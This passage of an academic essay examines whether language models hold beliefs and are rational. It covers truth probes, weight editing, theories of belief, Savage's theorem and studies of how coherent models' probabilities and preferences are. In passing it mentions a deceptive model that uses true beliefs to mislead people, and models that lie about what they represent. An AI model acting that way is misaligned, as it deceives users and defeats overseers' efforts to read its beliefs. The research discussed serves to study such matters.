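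Another proposal identified the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activation that the statement produces in the hidden units, which Ramsey and colleagues recorded as (21, 75, 73, 12). They replied that a belief can last for years, as most people's belief that kangaroos are marsupials has, while an activation pattern disappears as soon as the input changes. Identifying the belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern would avoid this problem. But the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another stayed idle, as could happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

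Andy Clark replied that they had compared networks at the wrong level. Cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups activation patterns by similarity, can show that two networks with very different weights sort their inputs in much the same way.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, placed the mistake between the second and third steps. A representation spread over many units can still cause things, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it can't. Egan compared beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with its own effect on the body, even though its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. In the same way, a belief could be a single cause in psychology without being a single part of a network. Egan also cited Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel's very simple network, in which one could add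 or delete a single representation even though it was spread across the network.

The gene comparison shows that discrete beliefs could be stored in a distributed way, but not that any particular network has them. Othello-GPT is a better example than was available in 1995. Its representation of a single square is spread over many numbers, yet researchers could change it without much disturbing the representation of the other squares. But these representations concern only the current position and last only as long as the game. The dispute in 1990 was mainly about lasting beliefs, which a network would have to store in its weights.

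### Four tests for a belief in a language model

Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that a language model's dispositional beliefs would be in its weights and its occurrent beliefs in its activations. Most research has looked at activations, usually by testing whether the model represents a sentence as true or false while processing it.

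*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why researchers should look for beliefs inside a language model instead of relying on its behaviour. One can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they choose happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may have no interest in it. Asking the model what it believes is also unreliable, as the same two philosophers point out in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. But researchers can read and alter every number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation of truth found this way is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements.

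Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe attributes to a model be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know about, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. The test statements have to be settled facts, which excludes "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But settled facts also tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and the probe might be detecting one of those instead of truth.

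**Coherence.** If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" equally. The method should also work on compound sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one.

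**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading beliefs should work for cities, numbers and any other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each domain might have beliefs in some sense, but people would have no systematic way to find them. An unchanged model can therefore fail this test with present methods and pass it with better ones.

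To count as a belief, a representation must be one the model uses when it decides what to write. Suppose a researcher shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using that representation. In general, the change in output that would show this is harder to predict, because it also depends on the model's goals. A deceptive model would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one, but it would use them to mislead people.

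These tests set a weaker standard than propositional modularity. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones is the same for all sentences, and the rest of the content comes from the input. Network A's output unit was similar, since its activation was high for every true statement. A language model could therefore pass all four tests without having a separate part of its weights for each belief.

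### Why early truth probes failed

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes did well. Their data included statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, around the 50% expected from guessing.

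A simple model shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the network's activations are:

`x = t·a + t·p·b`

Here a and b are two directions at right angles. With ordinary statements only, the activations are always t(a + b), so a probe learns to measure how far they point along a + b. For a negated statement the measurement comes out as:

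`t(a − b)·(a + b) = t(|a|² − |b|²)`

If a and b are equally long, this is zero whether the statement is true or false, and the probe does no better than chance. If b is longer, the probe is wrong every time. The network could still distinguish true negated statements from false ones perfectly, because the direction a separates them whatever the value of p.

This can only be part of the explanation, since Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe failed even after some training on other negated sentences. But in 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in several language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when their classifier used both directions, it could separate unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B.

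Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels. Their method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, so it relies on coherence instead of accuracy. It also turned out to be fragile, because too many properties besides truth fit this pattern. One is "most Westerners believe this", since if most Westerners believe a statement, they generally don't believe its negation.

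Evidence on the other two requirements, uniformity and use, was mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth differed even between positive and negated statements about cities, which counts somewhat against uniformity. They also tested for use with the kind of experiment Herrmann and Levinstein recommend. They asked a model whether a statement was true, swapped its apparent representation of truth for one of falsehood, and checked whether its answer changed.

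### Later results on the four tests

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four tests. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads in language models. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and attention heads carry information from one word to another. They used controls to check that the probes were detecting information already in the model rather than learning the task themselves.

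Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, so the models also met the uniformity requirement fairly well. Coherence was only moderate. The results for individual attention heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by a fairly undemanding causal role.

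Moderate coherence matters more for some purposes than for others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a formal theory of probability can serve as a standard for measuring a model, so that departures from it can be studied. A logical theory that requires consistency gives less guidance about a system that is only mostly consistent.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when a model takes back a wrong answer it has just given. Probes indicated that models tended to represent the answers they kept as correct and the ones they withdrew as incorrect, even where this did not match the facts. Steering the activations towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and steering them towards "incorrect" made retractions much more common. Models steered towards "incorrect" first produced more information about the answer, such as a person's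 birthplace, instead of stopping. This representation can therefore be wrong, and the model still acts on it, as one would expect of a belief.

### Editing a single fact

To look for lasting beliefs, researchers have to change the weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for editing one fact in a language model, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. They treated one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a memory. Given a list of numbers k that stands for the tower, the matrix returns another list, Wk, that carries what the model recalls about it. A simplified version of their edit makes it return a new list, v:

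`W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)`

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the memory now returns the new fact. For any input at right angles to k, the added term is zero and the output doesn't change. Yet the edit can alter every number in the matrix. This is the possibility Egan defended, that someone can change one fact without changing the others even if the network spreads that fact over all the weights in a matrix.

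In practice inputs are seldom exactly at right angles, so an edit can change other facts too. It also often fails to change the facts it should. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues edited facts such as who the British prime minister is, then asked questions that depended on them, such as whom the prime minister is married to. The edited models could usually state the new fact but did very badly on the dependent questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits in the same year and also found that the models did not update related facts consistently. The simpler approach of stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, did better.

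Critics of Ramsey and colleagues' networks doubted that such a network could learn a single new proposition without massive retraining. In the edited models, the new fact is too isolated, which is almost the opposite problem. Human beliefs are less separate than the example of Henry's car keys implies. Egan points out that someone who forgets that they unplugged the phone also stops believing that nobody can call them.

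The poor results may partly reflect the editing methods, since a model might store a fact in several places and an edit might change only one of them. All these tests also used models from 2023 or earlier. But ordinary training can leave similar gaps. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned "A is B" can't produce "B is A". Such a model has stored something more like a one-way association than a belief it can use in any direction.

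### One network under different theories of belief

Suppose an edited model answers "Rome" when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, but "Paris" when someone asks where to fly to see it. Whether it believes the tower is in Rome depends partly on what a belief is.

Representationalists about belief, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief requires an internal state with the right content and causal role. A representationalist who examined the model might find that the edit had created a state that means "in Rome". That state controls the direct answer but doesn't affect travel advice, so it plays only a small part of a belief's role.

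Interpretationists, whose view resembles Newell's account of knowledge, need no such examination, because they consider only which beliefs and desires best explain the model's behaviour. Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. His best-known example is a chess program that a rival designer described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description helped predict the program's play, although no part of the program stated such a rule. Neither a belief that the tower is in Rome nor a belief that it is in Paris predicts both of the edited model's answers, so an interpretationist has little reason to attribute either.

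On Dennett's view, the first step of the 1990 argument also fails. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, folk psychology never required separate inner causes, and a network without them is not evidence against it. Egan, by contrast, accepts in her reply that beliefs are inner causes.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel counts Dennett's view as one form of superficialism, which holds that belief depends entirely on facts that are fairly easy to observe and not on a system's inner design. On such views, if a block of balsa wood would always act exactly like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would share that person's belief. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism produces those dispositions.

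Schwitzgebel's own version includes conscious experience among the relevant dispositions, which makes it very hard to settle whether a machine believes anything. He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires the right behaviour whether or not the system is conscious. A language model has the belief* that P if it consistently states P when asked about it, brings P up where it is relevant, rarely denies P or its obvious consequences, draws conclusions from P together with its other beliefs*, and keeps doing so until it encounters contrary evidence. The edited model meets the first condition but fails several others, so it is at best an in-between case.

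The theories mostly agree about this model because its behaviour and its internal organisation have the same defect. They disagree about the lookup table described earlier, which lists the right action for every goal and history. The table would behave like an agent with accurate beliefs about the traffic, so on a purely behavioural view it would have those beliefs. A representationalist would deny this, because no state of the table represents the chance of a jam.

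Schwitzgebel's main argument is practical. People care what a friend believes because they want to know what the friend will do, feel and conclude, and the friend's inner design matters only as far as it affects these. Explanations that use "because" don't require a separate inner cause, since a glass can break because it was fragile. Clouseau is a harder case for this view. Either of his beliefs alone would have led him to the same conclusion, so what he would have concluded without one of them doesn't show which he used. Schwitzgebel can appeal to what passed through Clouseau's mind, but someone who defines belief by outward behaviour alone may have to accept that there is no answer.

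### Whether language models have stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both theories to language models. They first collect conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation: that internal states carry information, that they affect behaviour, that reasoning with them follows familiar patterns, that their structure mirrors what they represent, and that a selection process produced them. They argue that language models meet all these conditions, though some only to a degree.

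Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. As evidence that these representations have structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, a text-only model, saw examples pairing shades of red with numerical colour codes and could then match blues to their codes. It must already have had some information about how the colours relate to one another. As evidence that the representations affect what a model writes, they describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which activated candidate rhyming words before it wrote the line of a poem that led up to them.

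Beliefs also require dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. The best evidence comes from coding agents. These agents divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. This behaviour is easy to describe in terms of what they believe about the code and what they want it to do. But users set their goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, although those that keep notes are a partial exception. Their apparent goals may also come from several sources, including training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority.

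The most serious difficulty, in their view, is instability, since a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and gave the correct answer, cobalt. Schwitzgebel found the models of that time very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and accepted that they might have beliefs* of that sort. Better models will make fewer mistakes like the one about manganese, but the difficulty remains wherever their answers depend on how a question is worded.

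One response is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess has no interest in the poem the same model wrote the day before. This lets us attribute beliefs within a conversation, but it doesn't identify a single agent that believes the lasting information in the weights.

The other response is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. That could be true, but without further evidence it could be used to explain away any inconsistency. A truth probe that had passed the four tests could provide that evidence by showing the same internal judgement behind two conflicting answers. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would have to find a pattern in the answers.

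Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model, while its behaviour provides less evidence than a person's does. But if a representation guides behaviour under one wording of a prompt and not another, it hardly plays the role that representationalists require of a belief. As a next step, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest varying the prompts in strategic games and measuring whether the models' plans stay the same.

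## Rationality as a pattern of behaviour or as a way of reasoning

A language model whose plans changed with every rewording of a prompt would seem irrational. Nobody calls a toaster irrational for burning the bread, though. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, describe a toaster as arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the standards do apply and the person falls short of them. One argument puts every agent without stored beliefs in the same class as the toaster:

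1. To be rational is to have coherent attitudes, meaning beliefs, preferences and intentions that fit together. To be irrational is to have incoherent ones.
2. Attitudes are explicit representations.
3. An agent without explicit representations therefore has no attitudes, so it is neither rational nor irrational.

On the pattern view of rationality, an agent's attitudes depend on how it chooses, so it can have coherent attitudes whatever its internal structure. On the process view, a rational agent must also reach its conclusions in the right way. Whether the process view favours explicit representations depends on what reasoning requires. It may seem to, since a conclusion has to be drawn from something.

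### Savage's theorem

Much of the support for the pattern view comes from a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered an agent that chooses among acts, each of which has a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. Taking the motorway, for instance, gets the traveller to the gate in time if the road is clear and too late if it is jammed.

The theorem applies if the agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two acts. Its preferences must be transitive, so if it prefers the train to the taxi and the taxi to the bus, it must also prefer the train to the bus. The sure-thing principle also requires the agent, when comparing two acts, to ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. If the taxi and the bus would both arrive on time in dry weather, the choice between them should depend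 only on what would happen in the rain.

If the preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities P, along with a scale of values u for outcomes, such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when:

`Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s))`

Here s ranges over the possible states, and f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. Each side is an act's expected utility, the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

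Much as with Nayebi's lotteries, an observer can work out the agent's probabilities from its choices between bets, without looking inside the agent. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. The observer can offer the agent a choice between a bet on rain and a bet on a group of these sequences, and make the group larger until the agent switches to the coin bet. The size of the group at that point gives the agent's probability of rain to within about a thousandth.

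A few choices wouldn't be enough to identify an agent's beliefs, because the same choice can reflect either what the agent believes or what it wants. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) deals with this by asking a language model for its probabilities separately, then using its decisions to infer which mistakes it treats as serious. Savage instead assumed that an agent has preferences among all possible acts, including ones that nobody could perform. Richens and colleagues avoided such assumptions in their theorem on world models because current agents don't satisfy them.

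### A certain loss of 20 cents

Suppose someone sells an agent two bets, one that pays one dollar if it rains and one that pays one dollar if it doesn't, and the agent is willing to pay 60 cents for each.

| Weather | Agent pays | Agent receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.20 | $1.00 | loses 20 cents |
| No rain | $1.20 | $1.00 | loses 20 cents |

Either price would be reasonable alone, but together they imply a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, which add up to 120%. Prices that are too low also expose the agent to a sure loss. If it would sell each bet for 40 cents, someone could buy both for 80 cents and be certain to collect a dollar.

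Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the confidence that language models report. If those reports violate the laws of probability and someone treats them as betting prices, the loss is certain even if each bet takes place in a separate conversation.

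An observer can detect the incoherence from the prices alone, but has to assume that the agent cares only about the money. An agent that enjoys gambling might pay 20 cents for the entertainment.

### "As if" beliefs

Savage's theorem shows that an agent with suitable preferences chooses as if it had particular probabilities and values. Critics deny that choosing this way amounts to having beliefs. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

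For example, suppose an agent's degree of belief in each state is the square of Savage's probability, and the agent weights outcomes by the square root of its degrees of belief. It then makes the choices that Savage's formula predicts. But if Savage's probabilities for rain and no rain are 0.5 each, this agent believes each to degree 0.25, so its degrees of belief add up to 0.5 rather than 1.

One reply is that these are two notations for the same state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature. *Realism and representations in decision theory* treats this as the central question for anyone who thinks degrees of belief are real, because without an answer it is unclear what the usual probabilities describe. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that nothing in representation theorems shows that the probabilities they construct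 match the agent's degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that the theorems can neither define degrees of belief nor justify requiring them to obey the laws of probability.

Random behaviour raises a more basic problem, because it can fit conflicting beliefs equally well. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at every junction. If an observer assumes that the agent doesn't care where it ends up, every route is equally good and every choice maximises expected utility. The choices then fit a 90% belief that the motorway is jammed as well as they fit a 10% belief. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe a mouse wandering at random in a maze that contains no cheese. No other behaviour would be more likely to get it cheese, so its wandering fits the hypothesis that it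 is seeking cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness is a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property.

Savage's conditions exclude the coin-tosser, because they require an agent to prefer some outcomes to others. If the observer counts each toss as a real preference, the preferences soon violate transitivity, since random pairwise choices among three options form a cycle a quarter of the time. But researchers who fit beliefs to a limited record of choices may not check Savage's conditions, and they can fit beliefs to almost any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, warn that even a single number can encode arbitrary behaviour if nothing restricts how actions depend on it.

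The best defence is to require the fitted beliefs to predict choices that the researchers did not use to fit them. Beliefs fitted to half of the coin-tosser's choices predict the other half no better than guessing, which gives an interpretationist a reason to deny that the coin-tosser has beliefs. Passing this test doesn't show that an agent contains anything corresponding to the fitted numbers, but the pattern view doesn't require the agent to contain any such thing.

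Economists often work this way with people. In a 1987 study, John Rust worked out what decision model a man named Harold Zurcher was using to replace bus engines, relying on what Zurcher did rather than on talking to him. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker on language models replaces "beliefs" with "vectors" and then with "states" as the audience objects to each word. One reader's comment compares such research to Rust's study.

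### Reaching a conclusion because of the reasons for it

Two travel assistants are told that the airport road closes at eight and that it is now nine. Both reply that the road is closed. One works this out by combining the two messages, while the other finds the reply in a complete list of answers that someone copied from the first assistant, like the lookup table discussed earlier. They would give the same reply to any messages, so on a purely behavioural view they are equally rational. On the process view, only the assistant that combined the messages reasoned.

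The difference can't just be that the premises cause the conclusion. Suppose a traveller believes that it is after seven and that traffic is slow after seven. These beliefs cause a panic, and in the panic the traveller comes to believe that traffic is slow. The new belief follows from the other two and was caused by them, but the traveller didn't infer it from them.

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher John Broome describes reasoning as a process in which a person moves from some attitudes to a new one by following a rule that applies to their contents. The person doesn't have to state the rule, but must be disposed to act in line with it, and doing so must seem right to them. Broome also holds that the reasoner thinks the premises imply the conclusion. Nes lists this view in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, alongside Paul Boghossian's view that the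 reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion.

Boghossian's requirement is called the Taking Condition. As Hlobil presents it in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that. The panicking traveller fails the second part. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), Boghossian says he is interested in the psychological step from one belief to another, whether or not it is justified. Wright (2012) thinks the account is too narrow, because people also draw inferences from suppositions and from claims they think are false, without coming to believe the conclusion.

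McCarthy's kind of agent may not meet these standards either. Jerry Fodor described a machine that only changes the shapes of symbols, while respecting the logical relations between the propositions they express. The philosopher Declan Smithies finds it intuitive that someone could build such a machine without building a thinker capable of genuine deductive inference. If he is right, explicit sentences aren't enough for reasoning, even with a reliable procedure for handling them.

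The Taking Condition may also exclude much human reasoning. Boghossian later considered quick, effortless inferences, such as concluding from last night's rain that the streets are wet. The conclusion seems to come immediately, without a separate state of taking the premises to support it. He also discusses a child, Jack, who sees Jill's bicycle during hide and seek. If a child can infer something without thinking about whether the premises support the conclusion, a theory of reasoning can't require that thought in every case.

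### Lewis Carroll's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue which shows that some steps in reasoning can't depend on further premises. His example came from geometry, but the logical agent's sentences about traffic will do:

- A: If it is after seven, traffic is slow.
- B: It is after seven.
- Z: Traffic is slow.

Carroll's Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z is true. However many premises he adds, the Tortoise can accept them all without drawing the conclusion.

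The logical agent avoids this because its program acts on the sentences in its knowledge base. Whenever the program finds both "if X, then Y" and X, it adds Y. A programmer could also write this rule into the knowledge base as a sentence, but the program would then need another rule for using that sentence. Without a program to act on its sentences, a knowledge base would never produce a conclusion, however many sentences it held.

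The regress also threatens the Taking Condition. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, the thinker still has to get from the premises and this belief to the conclusion, which looks like another inference that would need its own taking belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, answer that the basic steps follow rules built into the mind's architecture. They argue that making such a step is enough for an implicit kind of taking, and they analyse the explicit kind separately.

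A network's weights could supply dispositions of this sort. Every reasoner must have some rules that it simply follows, so failing to find a trained agent's rules of inference written down doesn't show that it can't reason. But Carroll's argument concerns the steps, not the premises and conclusions they connect. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's rules still operate on mental representations. The wet-ground circuit is a simple example, in which a memory cell stands for a condition and wiring carries out the step. On the process view, someone who credits a network with reasoning should be able to point to states with particular contents, which need not be sentences, and show that one leads to another because of those contents.

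### How coherent language models' probabilities are

Researchers can test a language model for the kind of incoherence that would lose money on bets without settling whether the model reasons. One difficulty, as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out, is that a language model has no single probability for an answer. For example, the probability the model gives to the first token of an answer may not match what it would go on to write. Many researchers therefore ask the model to state probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other.

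Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used problems in which a model has to infer something that the text never states. Suppose a traffic service reports that the road is closed, and its past reports give some idea of whether it is careful or careless. The probabilities should satisfy:

`P(closed) = P(careful) × P(closed | careful) + P(careless) × P(closed | careless)`

If the model assigns a 60% probability to the service being careful, and a 90% probability to the road being closed if the service is careful and 50% if it is careless, it should assign a 74% probability to the road being closed. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. He also reworded some questions to distinguish unstable answers from a persistent inconsistency.

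| Model | Average gap | Persistent inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap for different reasons. Most of GLM's gap came from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would help, while Gemini's inconsistencies mostly remained after rewording. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most problems but badly off on a few, which raises its persistent figure because that measure gives large gaps more weight.

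Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.34, about four times its average gap. Within every model, though, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors. This is partly inevitable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right, but someone who doesn't know the truth can still use incoherence as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

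A model's probabilities can also satisfy one law of probability and violate a related one. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events occurring together as more likely than one of them alone, but that its probabilities moved in the wrong direction in 29% of cases as the "dose" of some factor increased.

Smolin and Wilder asked whether one degree of belief could explain many different responses. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some requiring a probability and others a decision. They posed the same decision in three equivalent ways. A model might have to act if the probability was above a third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet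 that would win two points or lose one.

For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some answers predicted the others well. The predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for kinds of decisions and areas that the researchers had not used in fitting. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions often changed with the framing. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of capable models' behaviour. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

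Models also give fairly stable answers when asked the same question again. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeated questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often did.

The evidence on changes of belief is less favourable. Imran and colleagues found that larger models follow Bayes' theorem more closely, but these models could still make substantial errors. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* estimated from models' activations how strongly they would believe one statement given another. At most 0.206% of these estimates were exactly coherent, with a tolerance of one part in a hundred million. Under such a strict standard, this result shows that exact coherence is rare, but not that the typical error is large.

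### Whether their preferences fit together

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that language models have coherent preferences. They presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic mug, and asked which the model preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order for half of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the formula:

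`P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )`

Φ turns the difference between two outcomes' utilities into a probability, so the model should nearly always choose an outcome with a much higher utility and choose each about equally often when the utilities are similar.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0% of its preferences on held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random choices. This answers the objection based on random behaviour, at least for these questions. Larger models were generally more coherent, and their choices between gambles came closer to maximising expected utility.

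Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitted utilities are easy to obtain and that the real test is whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For "a human is happy for ten minutes", the versions ran from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. Models compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. They should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

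On average, only 59.5% of these sequences passed. In an example on the project's website, *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ordinary happiness over saving an alligator less often than it chose mild happiness over saving one. Yet when models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Larger models weren't always more coherent, and letting a model reason before answering made more difference than size did:

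| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues' test is much stricter than Mazeika and colleagues'. One small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, even if the model still prefers both versions to the alternative and there is therefore no cycle. Most sequences rose overall on Ajayi and colleagues' other measures. Their results are therefore compatible with a utility function that predicts most choices, but they show that such a function can hide reversals in the cases where a user might most want to rely on it.

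Other critics doubt that the stated preferences guide action. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues mainly asked models to choose between descriptions of abstract or unrealistic outcomes, and argues for studying real tasks instead. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, but the preferences failed to work as incentives. An agent with consistent rankings that have little influence on what it does would fit a theory of coherent answers better than a theory of rational action.

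A related problem affects software that uses a language model to estimate what a person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical estimates, such as how much someone would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this finding doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues.

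### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

All these studies measure models against a standard, but Hofweber and colleagues ask whether the standard applies. They assume that language models have internal representations but argue that this isn't enough for belief. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining that you are a head chef isn't defective if you aren't one. If a language model is trained only to predict text, a false internal representation of the world isn't defective as long as it helps with the predictions. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and is arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Much of its training text is also contradictory, so coherence could even make its predictions worse.

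Later training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and false or contradictory states are defective. Hofweber and colleagues accept that the connection between reward and truth may be indirect, since human raters reward what they think is true.

An agent that aims at truth also has a reason to keep its probabilities coherent that doesn't involve money, which a language model may not care about. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Suppose we measure distance from the truth by adding up the squared errors. The agent that gave 60% to both rain and no rain is then at a distance of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. If it had given 50% to each, the distance would have been 0.50 either way.

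To apply this to a language model, Hofweber and colleagues define its degree of belief in a statement p from the probabilities of its possible replies to the question "Is it the case that p?":

`cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))`

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for replies that disagree. If a model would agree with probability 45%, disagree with probability 15% and otherwise avoid the question, its degree of belief is 0.75. The definition doesn't force the values for a statement and its negation to add up to one, so a model can fail the test. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies, because it relies on what the model would say.

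Ajayi and colleagues' results give this account some support. The version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text passed 10.1% of their sequences, while the version with further training passed 79.5% without reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because they read the first model's preferences from its token probabilities, but one would expect this difference if later training makes a model more coherent.

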